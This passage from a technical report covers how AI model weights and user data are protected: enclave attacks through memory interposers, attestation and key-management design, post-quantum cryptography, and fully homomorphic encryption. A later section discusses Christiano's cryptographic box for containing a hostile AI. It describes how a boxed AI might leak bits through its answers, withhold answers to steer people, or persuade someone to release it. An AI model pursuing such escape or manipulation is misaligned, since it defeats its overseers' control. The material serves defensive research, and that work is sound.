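| Eight H200s or B300s | Fine-tuning | 18–32% less throughput | Verma and Drean |

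A provider that loses 3% of its throughput needs about three extra servers for every hundred. If it loses 30% to 40%, it needs between 43 and 67. The lowest figures come from people with a commercial interest in the technology. NVIDIA reports up to 98% of normal speed for its Blackwell chips, and Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, a company that serves all its models from enclaves. But Verma and Drean also published the worst figure in the table, and they found a slowdown of about 1% with well-tuned software. The low figures seem achievable for providers willing to rework their software.

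Some common optimisations, such as speculative decoding, work badly in confidential mode. Speculative decoding guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them, which requires more communication between the CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. Soleimani and colleagues had already shown that it also makes the timing of encrypted replies more revealing.

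The largest models need more than eight GPUs. VentureBeat describes NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, as the first platform to extend confidential computing to a whole rack. It encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA advertises "near-unencrypted performance" in *Confidential AI Solutions*, but none of the measurements in the table used more than eight GPUs, and smaller systems lost more speed as GPUs were added. With one request at a time, Verma and Drean's test model kept 59% of its normal speed when split over four GPUs and 46% over eight.

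Better hardware may remove much of this overhead. Intel and AMD have each designed a way for a device to exchange data directly with an enclave's memory, without a bounce buffer. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), NVIDIA's confidential GPUs did not yet support either.

### Who uses enclaves for AI

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out enclaves on their clouds. Meta uses enclaves for Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Private Processing among the systems affected by a weakness in how clients check which machine they have reached. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute handle requests too demanding for a phone. Each runs models on chips designed by the company that operates it, so users have to trust one company in both roles.

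These services mainly protect users' data. Anthropic also wants to protect its model weights, but it describes its work as early research and says it is too soon to predict which features will result.

### Attacks through the memory slot

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an *interposer*, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. KU Leuven, one of the universities behind Battering RAM, said its device cost less than 50 euros. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a cost range of $50 to $1,000 for the two attacks. Intel (2025) confirmed that both could expose SGX's attestation keys.

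The third attack, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), worked on servers with current DDR5 memory. The researchers built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which a dishonest operator already has. The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that passed Intel's own checks as fully up to date. They could then run unprotected programs and still pass both Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation. One of these programs was a front end for a language model, so a user could have received valid proof of privacy while the operator read every prompt.

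*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a fourth attack in September 2026, which uses a cheap DDR5 interposer that someone can install in minutes. The interposer drops some writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The attack affected Intel's and AMD's enclaves, and on Intel TDX the researchers used it to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestations.

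### Why identical ciphertexts matter

WireTap and TEE.fail exploited deterministic memory encryption, in which the ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the memory address. Writing the same value to the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext. If an address holds either "yes" or "no", an observer sees only two ciphertexts there, and once they know which one means "yes", they can read every later change without the key. Programs that use cryptographic keys handle many small, predictable values, and Chuang and colleagues recovered keys by recognising these values from their ciphertexts.

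AMD's newer chips hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, which stops the software version of this attack. An interposer can still read the ciphertext from the wires, and Chuang and colleagues used theirs to extract signing keys from a protected virtual machine on one of these chips.

DDRop exploits a different omission: the encryption cannot check *freshness*, or whether the data is the latest version. AMD's table of page owners can detect a hypervisor that swaps pages, but not a memory module that never received the last write.

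Intel's original SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, which prevented attacks based on repeated ciphertexts. It supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, about a two-thousandth of what the example server's weights need. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up the stronger encryption to support up to a terabyte, and has said an update can't change the encryption on existing chips. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

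### What the vendors exclude

Intel and AMD both replied that they don't promise their products will stop physical attacks. Intel declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, though it pointed to an optional integrity mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the DDR5 attack doesn't change its position, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

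The vendors had published these limits in advance, so they didn't break a promise. But the limits are hard to reconcile with the way companies sell enclaves. Asad and colleagues point out that the company running the hypervisor usually owns the building too, and that SEV-SNP is designed to protect against the company only in its first role. An operator who can send a technician to the server can therefore get around the protection. RAND's two highest security levels call for enclaves with protection against physical attacks, which these products don't provide on their own.

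AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack on its security processor. AMD fixed the flaw in December 2025, even though the attack was out of scope.

For now, the main defence is to keep attackers away from the machines. Sakurai proposes that organisations sign certificates for the processors they own, so that a customer can check that an enclave is running in, for example, a guarded data centre. The check adds about 5 milliseconds. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own chips. Both schemes help against an outsider who owns a server and pretends it belongs to a cloud provider, but not against the provider's own staff. Sakurai explicitly does not cover attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines.

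### Attacks that need no physical access

Vendors can't treat attacks by a malicious hypervisor as out of scope, because the product is meant to stop them. In 2026, researchers found several such attacks on AMD chips. Tom's Hardware reports that one of them, Fabricked, gave a malicious cloud host full read and write access to SEV-SNP virtual machines, worked every time and needed no physical access. It exploited how AMD's chips route memory traffic during start-up. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software attack on the same routing system, with similar results. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports a third attack, Skyfall, that also exposes data in SEV-SNP virtual machines.

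A protected virtual machine can also leak information through side channels. It shares caches and other parts of the processor with the hypervisor, which can learn something from how the machine uses them. AMD has made this harder but does not guarantee protection against side channels. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) stress that virtual machines protected by Intel TDX, which some companies use for private AI inference, also share physical hardware with their hosts.

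For model weights, forged attestations are more dangerous than a leak from one enclave. TEE.fail, DDRop, Fabricked and Mior all made them possible. An attacker who can forge an attestation can request the key from the key management service without breaking into the server that holds the weights. If the service accepts the forgery, the attacker can decrypt a stolen copy on their own machine.

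## Attestation and key exchange

An inference server's enclave starts without the key that decrypts the model weights and has to fetch it from a key management service (KMS). The connection runs through the host, whose operator can read, alter or redirect all the traffic. Key exchange lets the enclave and the KMS agree on a secret that the operator can't learn by reading the traffic. Attestation lets the KMS check that it is dealing with the approved program, not with the operator.

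### Agreeing on a secret in public

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the best-known method of key exchange in 1976. It uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means dividing each result by the prime and keeping only the remainder. In a toy version, the enclave and the KMS use the prime 23 and the base 5, both of which the operator may know.

The enclave picks a secret number, 6. It computes 5⁶ = 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8, and sends the 8. The KMS picks 15 as its secret, and because 5¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 19, it sends 19. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

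Enclave: 19⁶ mod 23 = 2

KMS: 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

The results match because both sides computed 5⁹⁰ mod 23, one as (5¹⁵)⁶ and the other as (5⁶)¹⁵. They now share the key 2, which neither sent.

The operator has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19. To find the key, they would have to work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. That takes at most 22 attempts here, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to do it with a 3,072-bit prime (925 digits). Most systems now do similar arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve, where 256-bit numbers are meant to give about the same protection.

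### Who is at the other end

Diffie–Hellman doesn't verify either side's identity. An operator who controls the connection can pick a secret, say 13, and send 5¹³ mod 23 = 21 to both sides in place of the real values. The enclave then computes 21⁶ mod 23 = 18 and the KMS computes 21¹⁵ mod 23 = 7. The operator can compute both numbers, so they can decrypt what the KMS sends, read the weights' key, re-encrypt it for the enclave and pass it on without either side noticing.

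Attestation prevents this by tying the enclave's public value to its code. The hardware signs one statement containing the hash of the running program and the 8 it just generated. If the operator replaces the 8 with 21, the signature no longer matches. The operator could run their own program in a genuine enclave and get a valid signature on 21, but the KMS would refuse the statement because it would contain the wrong program's hash.

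The enclave generates a new, or *ephemeral*, key pair for the key exchange. An operator who resends an old attestation therefore gets back an encrypted key that they cannot decrypt, because the only copy of the private key was lost when the program that held it stopped.

The enclave must also check the KMS's certificate to confirm that it has reached the real KMS, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in this check could let an attacker intercept and manipulate the enclave's messages to the KMS.

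### From measured code to decrypted weights

In their design, the weights' key sits in storage in wrapped form, encrypted under a second key that never leaves the KMS. Releasing it takes six steps:

1. The hardware hashes the program, its operating system and the start-up software as they load.
2. The enclave creates its ephemeral key pair, and the hardware signs the hashes together with the public key.
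3. The enclave sends this attestation and the wrapped key to the KMS.
4. The KMS checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that its policy allows a program with those hashes to have the key. It should also refuse an enclave in debug mode, because an operator can watch such a program run.
5. The KMS unwraps the weights' key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
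6. The enclave decrypts the key with its private key, and then uses it to decrypt the weights.

A client can make a similar check before sending a confidential file. The client's computer verifies the attestation, then encrypts the file with the public key it contains, so only the approved program can read the file. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) calls this pair of checks "mutual attestation". The name is slightly misleading, because the model's owner and the client each check the enclave, not each other.

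The client's attestation check gives little protection if the provider decrypts traffic at the edge of its network and then forwards it to the enclave, as ordinary web services often do. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires any component that can read weights, prompts, answers or even details of the request to be inside the attested boundary.

### Where the KMS runs

A thief who gets permission to use the key in a KMS can decrypt the weights it protects without knowing the key. The security of the weights therefore depends on who controls that permission. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the KMS.

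| Where the KMS runs | Who could override its policy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At the cloud provider, in the model owner's account | The owner's cloud administrators, anyone who steals their login, and the provider | The company hosting the server also controls the key |
| On a machine belonging to the model owner | Whoever administers that machine, and its host if the owner rents it | The owner must build a secure KMS and check attestations correctly |
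| Inside the inference enclave | Nobody, unless they can change the approved code or break the enclave | The key has to survive a restart |

The cloud provider's key management service (KMS) is the most convenient place to keep the decryption key because it may already support attestation checks. But a thief with an administrator's login could copy the encrypted weights and change the policy for releasing the key, without compromising the enclave.

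If the KMS runs on the owner's own machine, the cloud administrators hold the encrypted weights and somebody else controls the key, so an attacker has to compromise both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this arrangement eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, which seems too strong, since somebody has to administer the owner's machine as well.

RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the KMS to be inside the enclave, where the key can be created and never leave. However, some enclaves have no permanent storage. The owner could keep one running continuously with the key in its encrypted memory, but a power cut would destroy the key. Recovery would require another copy of the weights, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying unencrypted copies because they are easier to steal.

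Wherever the KMS runs, it should log every use of the key. The example server needs the key only when it starts, so a request at any other time would be suspicious. For especially risky models, the owner can also keep the KMS offline until a server needs to load the weights.

A cipher can become unsafe if one key encrypts too much data, which is a problem for large model weights. AES-GCM, a common way of using the AES cipher, allows about 69 GB in one message, so a terabyte of weights must be split into at least 15 separately encrypted pieces.

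### Which code, and whether it leaks

An attestation shows which code is running but doesn't show whether that code leaks data. The hostile program that hid weights in its answers had a valid attestation. To rely on a hash, somebody has to establish that the source code doesn't leak and that the running program was built from that source.

Auditing the source code can help if everyone with something at stake can read it. If only the model's owner and the cloud provider share the code, the client has to trust them. If the code is open source, the client can also check it or pay someone to. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose program that loads any model and rarely changes, which makes repeated audits affordable. The program can't contain built-in secrets, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that outsiders can reverse-engineer it. NVIDIA's design instead packages the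 whole inference service as an encrypted image. That suits the model's owner but leaves the client nothing to audit unless the owner publishes the source.

Auditors also miss bugs. The enclave has to process replies from services such as the KMS, and a hostile host can send malformed replies to exploit a bug in the code that handles them. If the attack works, the attacker controls the program, but the attested hash still matches because the hardware computed it at start-up. Less software in the enclave probably means fewer such bugs, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs.

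### Checking the build

Being able to read the source code doesn't help if the company's build system turns it into a different program. Two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different files, because compilers insert things like the date. A *reproducible build* removes those differences, so everyone who builds the same source gets identical bytes and therefore the same hash. One party publishes the program, and the others build it from source and compare the hashes.

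This would expose an attacker who had altered the program on one company's build machine, but not one who had altered a compiler that every party downloaded. Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging it as an enclave. Where that isn't possible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, which takes more judgement than comparing two hashes.

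Who builds the program also matters. If the model's owner builds it alone, the client can't be sure that the owner hasn't added a way to read prompts. If the cloud provider builds it alone, the owner has the same worry about the weights.

### Old versions and editable policies

A program can be correctly built and contain no malicious code but still have a known bug. Suppose version 7 of the enclave program has a flaw that lets an attacker take it over, and the company moves all its servers to version 8. If the KMS still accepts version 7's hash, an attacker who controls any suitable host can start version 7 on genuine hardware, exploit the flaw and request the key with an accurate attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

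The remedy is to remove the old hash from the policy. If an operator removes it too early, servers that still run version 7 can't get the key again after a restart. The policy also has to exclude outdated processor firmware. For example, AMD's fix for a flaw in its security processor protects the key only if the KMS rejects attestations from chips without the fix.

Anyone who can edit the KMS policy can add the hash of a program they wrote themselves. An attacker could get permission to edit it by deceiving an administrator, stealing an access token or recruiting an insider. Anthropic plans to require several engineers to review code before its loader will accept it. Requiring the same review for every change to the KMS policy would prevent an attacker from changing it with only one stolen login.

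### Recorded traffic and post-quantum keys

A "harvest now, decrypt later" thief can copy the encrypted weights and record the exchange in which the KMS released the key. If that exchange used Diffie–Hellman, a large enough quantum computer could work out its secrets and recover the key, without breaking the cipher that protects the weights. Changing the key after the theft would not protect the stolen copy.

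How much this matters depends on how long the data must stay secret. Merger terms lose most of their value once the companies announce the deal, and model weights lose theirs as better models become available, but medical records can stay sensitive for a lifetime.

Symmetric encryption is in less danger. The best general quantum attack would roughly halve the effective length of a key, so a 256-bit key would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps to find. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on AES that its researchers found in July with Claude Mythos Preview. The attack works only on "round-reduced" AES, a version with some of the cipher's repeated scrambling steps removed, and doesn't affect systems in use.

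The main replacement for Diffie–Hellman is ML-KEM, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised. The enclave creates a key pair and publishes the public key. The KMS uses it to produce a random shared secret and a ciphertext, then sends the ciphertext to the enclave. Only the enclave's private key can recover the secret from the ciphertext.

ML-KEM can use the same attestation procedure, except that the enclave has to include a hash of its public key in the attestation and send the key separately. Attestations from AMD and Intel chips have room for only 64 bytes of the enclave's own data. The public key for the middle of ML-KEM's three versions is 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for X25519, a common elliptic-curve method.

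A *hybrid* runs an older key exchange alongside ML-KEM and derives the final key from both secrets, so an attacker has to break both. This helps because newer methods have had less scrutiny. The July research that produced the attack on AES also significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists most web servers and browsers, Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH among the systems that already support ML-KEM. A British official quoted in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) said that about 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Someone designing a new boundary therefore has little reason to rely on the older exchange alone.

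### Anthropic's lattice results

ML-KEM's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One form of the problem is to solve a large set of linear equations that each contain a small random error. To save space, ML-KEM builds the equations from structured blocks, each defined by *n* = 256 numbers. Its stronger versions use more blocks of the same size.

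On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the company found it using unreleased Claude models. If the number of blocks is fixed, the running time is

*n*^O(log *n*)

which mathematicians call quasi-polynomial. Cryptographers had expected exponential growth, where doubling *n* roughly squares the cost of an attack. With the simplest version of the new formula, *n*^(log₂ *n*), doubling *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies the cost by only about 131,000.

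That describes only how the amount of computation grows, and it starts very high. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Even against the smallest version of ML-KEM, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. By comparison, trying every 256-bit key takes 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

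Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, though systems that use them are less efficient. CIRG expects someone to improve the new attack soon, but nobody knows whether the improvements will reduce the computation it needs at *n* = 256. Fully homomorphic encryption commonly uses structured lattices with a much larger *n*, where the new attack improves most on older ones.

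The panel recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because breaking the older systems takes a far smaller quantum computer than this attack does. It also advises using the strongest version an application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a method quickly, which NIST calls crypto agility. Ryan advises organisations that already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed replacement is the greater risk.

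NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to speed up the transition "aggressively", starting with high-risk systems.

### The unpublished findings

The undisclosed discoveries that the National Security Agency (NSA) warned about on 2 December may be more urgent than the lattice results. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a joint statement by US agencies that the discoveries affect some cryptography now in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not name any algorithms. The next day, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice paper. According to Martin, the technology chief would not say whether it involved quantum computers.

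Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The evidence is indirect, because Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA tells operators to remove several methods but doesn't call them broken, and that the government doesn't currently approve any of them for its most sensitive systems.

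*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other hints. The security writer Bruce Schneier has heard from a source he considers reliable that researchers have broken P-256, a widely used 256-bit elliptic curve. Cryptographers may call a method broken, however, while the attack is still impractical. Cloudflare received a briefing, and its chief executive advises assuming that both elliptic curves and RSA, another common public-key method, are affected. Valsorda thinks RSA might be fine for now.

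If Valsorda is right, the two sets of findings affect different parts of a sealed boundary:

| Part of the boundary | Usual protection | Lattice results | Unpublished findings, if they concern 256-bit curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights and encrypted memory | AES | No effect | No direct effect |
| Key exchange with the KMS and clients | Elliptic curves, often with ML-KEM | No practical effect so far | Exchanges without ML-KEM become readable, including recorded ones |
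| Attestation signatures | Elliptic curves | No effect until chips use lattice signatures | Attackers could forge signatures made with 256-bit curves |
| Hashes of code | SHA-384 | No effect | No effect |

Hybrid exchanges that combine X25519 with ML-KEM would still be safe, but only because of ML-KEM.

Neither newer reports nor a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December identified the algorithms. A day after the statement, Wheatley (2026) reported in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the agency was also considering tighter restrictions. Soghoian writes that the agency's proposed rules include security clearances and a "first look" at findings, and argues that stopping the research is unwise and won't work. In the meantime, designers can't find out which method is weak, so they have to plan to replace all the likely ones.

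Attestation signatures will probably be the hardest to replace. Key exchange is mostly software, but the chip signs attestations with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. Intel's attestations have used P-256, while AMD's have used the larger P-384, which Valsorda thinks might be adequate for a while. An attacker who can forge these signatures can request the weights' key from the KMS immediately, without waiting for old recordings to become readable.

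A US executive order from June requires the most important systems to use post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031. The NSA has warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to costly hardware replacement later. Until chips can sign attestations with a post-quantum method, a KMS could also require each server to prove its identity with a separate post-quantum certificate. That would stop an outsider with a forged attestation, but not an operator who can copy the certificate's private key from the server.

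## Running an AI on data that stays encrypted

An enclave needs a key because its program has to decrypt the data before computing on it. With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the server computes on encrypted data without the key and produces an encrypted answer that only the key's holder can read. Three cryptographers suggested the idea in 1978, and Craig Gentry published the first secure way to do it in 2009.

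### A toy scheme

Gentry, in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, explains FHE with a scheme that uses only whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number *p*, here 101. To encrypt a bit *m*, which is 0 or 1, the client picks a small random number *r* and a large one *q*, and computes

c = *m* + 2*r* + *pq*

The client decrypts the result by measuring its distance from the nearest multiple of 101. This distance is *m* + 2*r*, which is odd if the bit was 1 and even if it was 0.

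Suppose the client encrypts the bit 1 twice. With *r* = 2 and *q* = 7 the result is 1 + 4 + 707 = 712, and with *r* = 3 and *q* = 5 it is 1 + 6 + 505 = 512. The server doesn't know the key, but it can still add and multiply these numbers:

| Server's calculation | Result | Distance from a multiple of 101 | Decrypts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 712 + 512 | 1,224 | 12 | 0 |
| 712 × 512 | 364,544 | 35 | 1 |
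| 712 × 712 × 712 | 360,944,128 | 24 | 0, which is wrong |

Multiplying two bits gives their logical AND. Adding them gives XOR, if 1 plus 1 counts as 0. Programmers can build any computation from these two operations and the constant 1.

The third calculation fails because of *noise*, which is what cryptographers call the distance from a multiple of the key. The noise in 712 is 5, so multiplying three copies of 712 produces noise of 125. That is more than half of 101, so the client measures from the wrong multiple, gets 24, and reads a 0.

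Without the noise, every encrypted 0 would be an exact multiple of the key, 101, and anyone with a few of them could find the key by computing their greatest common divisor. A longer key allows more noise but makes the numbers enormous. At a security level of 128, Gentry's example sizes give a *q* of 34 billion bits, so one encrypted bit would take more than 4 GB. Practical systems use lattices instead and pack many values into each ciphertext.

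### Removing the noise

Decryption removes noise, but the server can't decrypt anything. In Gentry's solution, *bootstrapping*, the server receives a copy of the secret key encrypted under a second key. It runs the decryption procedure as an encrypted computation, with the encrypted key as an input. This produces a new encryption of the same bit under the second key.

Bootstrapping removes the old noise and adds a fixed amount of new noise. If the new noise is low enough to allow at least one more operation, the server can alternate between computing and bootstrapping indefinitely. Gentry compares this to a jeweller's assistant working in a locked glovebox whose gloves stiffen after a minute. The assistant puts the box inside a new one that already contains the first box's key, unlocks it there and continues working.

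Computing on encrypted data also prevents most shortcuts. A server searching a client's files has to process all of them, because skipping some would reveal that they were irrelevant. Many language models save work by using only some of their weights for each token, but an FHE server couldn't know which weights a token needed, so it would have to use all of them.

An enclave holds both the key and the readable data, so an attacker who breaks the chip's protections gets both, whereas one who copies the memory of a server using fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) gets only ciphertext. But FHE, unlike attestation, doesn't show which program the server ran. It also doesn't limit what the key holder can learn from the decrypted answer.

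### Christiano's cryptographic box

Paul Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed using FHE to contain an AI instead of protecting a client. Christiano, who later became known for his research on AI alignment, posted the idea on the forum LessWrong. He wanted a way to run an AI that might be far more intelligent than people and hostile to them, and still get something useful from it. His procedure has four steps:

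1. Encrypt the AI's program and all the data it needs, and run it under FHE for a fixed time.
2. Keep the secret key well away from the computer that runs the AI.
3. Delete the AI, then run a checking program on its output, also under FHE.
4. Decrypt one bit, which shows whether the output passed. Decrypt more only if it did.

Some readers objected that FHE encrypts data, not programs. Christiano answered that a program is also data for the interpreter that runs it, so the server can run a standard interpreter on an encrypted AI.

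If the encryption is secure, nobody watching the computer can tell whether it is running a dangerous AI or a harmless program. The AI therefore can't have any detectable effect on the outside world until someone uses the key. This guarantee is much closer to noninterference than anything an enclave offers, but it depends on several assumptions.

### Whether the encryption would hold

Practical FHE depends on the same family of lattice problems as ML-KEM. In *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, Smart identifies one of these problems, learning with errors, as the basis of FHE. Aaronson warned in *That IACR preprint* in 2024 that a full quantum break of learning with errors would destroy FHE too.

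Commenters on Christiano's post argued that people eventually break most ciphers and that a superintelligence would do it sooner. Christiano replied that intelligence doesn't help with a problem that is hard for every physical computer. That is true, but nobody has proved that the lattice problems are that hard. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks this is a good time for AI to get better at breaking ciphers. Unless AI undermines all the hard problems, people will have better reasons to trust the ones that survive.

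The AI in the box is badly placed to attack the encryption because it never sees its own ciphertext. Every encryption uses random numbers that the AI doesn't know, so it can't predict what an observer will see. This defeats an attack suggested by one commenter, in which the AI encrypts random messages with the public key until one comes out looking like readable text. A person or a second AI with a copy of the ciphertext is probably the greater threat.

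FHE software may also be insecure even if the mathematics behind it is sound. Pelissier's *New Key-Recovery Attacks Against FHE* describes practical attacks that extract the secret key from several established FHE libraries. The attacker needs slightly more power than the usual definition of security assumes.

### Whether anything can check the answer

Christiano first imagined asking the AI to design a second AI that was provably friendly to people. The checking program would test the proof, and only an approved AI could send a message out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubted that such a checker would ever be useful, because he thought it very unlikely that people could verify an AI built by a hostile superintelligence but couldn't build a friendly one themselves. The proofs he had in mind would ensure that an AI kept its good intentions while modifying itself, but wouldn't establish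 that a finished AI from an untrustworthy source had good intentions to begin with.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much it helps to have a superintelligence write the proof, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. He thought the hard part was defining friendliness precisely enough for anyone to prove it. He also conceded that certifying friendliness was probably incredibly hard, and suggested a more modest use for the box, which was to solve problems whose answers a simple program can check.

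A simple program can check some kinds of answer, such as a mathematical proof or a short program that correctly predicts experimental data. The checker can reject good answers without much harm, but it must never accept a bad one, because the AI may be searching for a bad answer that the checker will accept. Most commercial work can't be checked this way. No simple program can confirm that a review of a client's merger terms is correct, let alone that its wording is harmless.

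A later reply under the post, apparently by Christiano, still defends the cryptography but says he no longer endorses the idea or finds it interesting.

### How many bits to decrypt

If a problem has only one correct answer, the AI can't hide a message in it. Its only choice is whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit. If there are 1,024 acceptable answers, the AI can send 10 bits by choosing among them. A long proof can carry far more, because there are many ways to write it.

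Even one bit of output gives the AI some influence. A commenter pointed out that if people need a "yes", the AI can refuse to give it. People might then run a similar AI with more resources, which could suit the first AI better than helping. Each repeated run also lets out a little more information.

Nobody knows how many bits would be safe. Lysandre Terrisse, who has been trying to build such a box since 2023, thinks 65,536 bits (8,192 characters, or about three pages) would be more than enough for the AI to talk someone into releasing it. He suspects that even 256 bits (32 characters, or one encryption key) would be too many. He would prefer to decrypt nothing, but then the box would only make a reckless experiment less dangerous. The example server sends out 1,000 GB a day, so a box with limits like these couldn't replace it.

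### What the hardware still reveals

One commenter suggested that a boxed AI could send a message by pausing, as in Morse code. Someone who seems to be Christiano replied that the computer performs the same sequence of operations whatever the AI is thinking, so the AI has no way to pause. Heat and radio emissions reveal only operations on ciphertext.

The machine that holds the secret key is more vulnerable, because its emissions could reveal the key. In 1943, a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an American cipher machine emitted radio signals that gave away its messages, even though its one-time pad cipher was mathematically unbreakable. Christiano suggested running the computations that use the key on a quantum computer, which he thought could probably prevent such leaks.

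### A box with perfect secrecy

Terrisse wants a box that would stay secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. He first planned to use a quantum version of FHE, but in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* (2024), he showed that the scheme leaked information. One of its basic operations flips a bit only if a second bit is 1, so an observer could learn the second bit by checking whether the ciphertext had changed. His repair worked for some quantum operations, but too few to run every program.

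In *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* (2026), Terrisse replaced FHE with *secure multi-party computation*, a method from the 1980s that divides a secret among several computers. Suppose the secret is 3. Its owner picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 3, such as *y* = 3 + 2*x*, and gives each of three computers one point on it, such as (1, 5), (2, 7) and (3, 9). Many lines pass through any one point, so a single computer can't work out the secret, but two computers can by combining their points.

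If a second secret, 4, is on the line 4 + *x*, the computers also receive 5, 6 and 7. Each adds its own two numbers, which gives 10, 13 and 16. These are on a line that crosses the axis at 7, the sum of the secrets. If the computers multiply instead, they get 25, 42 and 63, which are on a curve that crosses the axis at 12, the product. Identifying the curve takes three points, so the computers have to exchange messages to turn it back into a line before they can keep multiplying. Real systems use a finite set of numbers, so that one point reveals nothing about the secret.

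Terrisse tested the method on the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation that can in principle run any program. The simulation ran only about three times slower than without protection. But the test didn't include network delays, because the three computers were simulated as lists in one Python program. He recommends keeping real machines at least a kilometre apart to prevent stray signals between them, which adds about 3.3 microseconds to each message. That is a long time for a processor, though many multiplications can share one exchange.

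The secrecy no longer depends on a hard mathematical problem, but it fails if any two of the three machines combine their data. Terrisse thought a superintelligence would have about a 95% chance of finding a flaw even in his original quantum design, which he believed at the time was perfectly secret.

### What encrypted inference costs

A 2024 estimate on LessWrong puts the overhead of fully homomorphic encryption at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times ordinary computing. According to the same source, better chips can't remove all of this overhead, because the encryption itself increases the amount of data and the number of operations, typically by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Several breakthroughs might reduce the overhead to a factor of 10 to 100, but even a factor of 10 would be too much for a company competing to train the best model.

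Parts of this estimate are unconvincing. In one example, FHE takes 9 seconds to multiply two numbers that a normal processor multiplies in nanoseconds, which would make FHE billions of times slower. The estimate also uses a formula in which the amount of computation doubles with each further step that depends on the one before. Gentry explains that with bootstrapping, the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of operations.

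Recent measurements do fall within the range. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B, a small language model with 8 billion weights, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens. Processing the prompt took 94.5 seconds on one H100 GPU and 25.3 seconds on eight. The paper doesn't give an unencrypted time, but an H100 needs about 5 milliseconds just to read the model's 16 GB of weights from memory. If an unencrypted run took only that long, encryption would make processing about 20,000 times slower on one GPU.

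The technology is improving quickly. Two months earlier, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a time of 366.4 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100. An older method that the team adapted for comparison took 1,651.9 seconds.

| Overhead | Where the figure comes from | Time to do one hour's ordinary computing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Christiano's hope in 2010 for future methods | 4 days |
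| 1,000 | LessWrong estimate, low end | 6 weeks |
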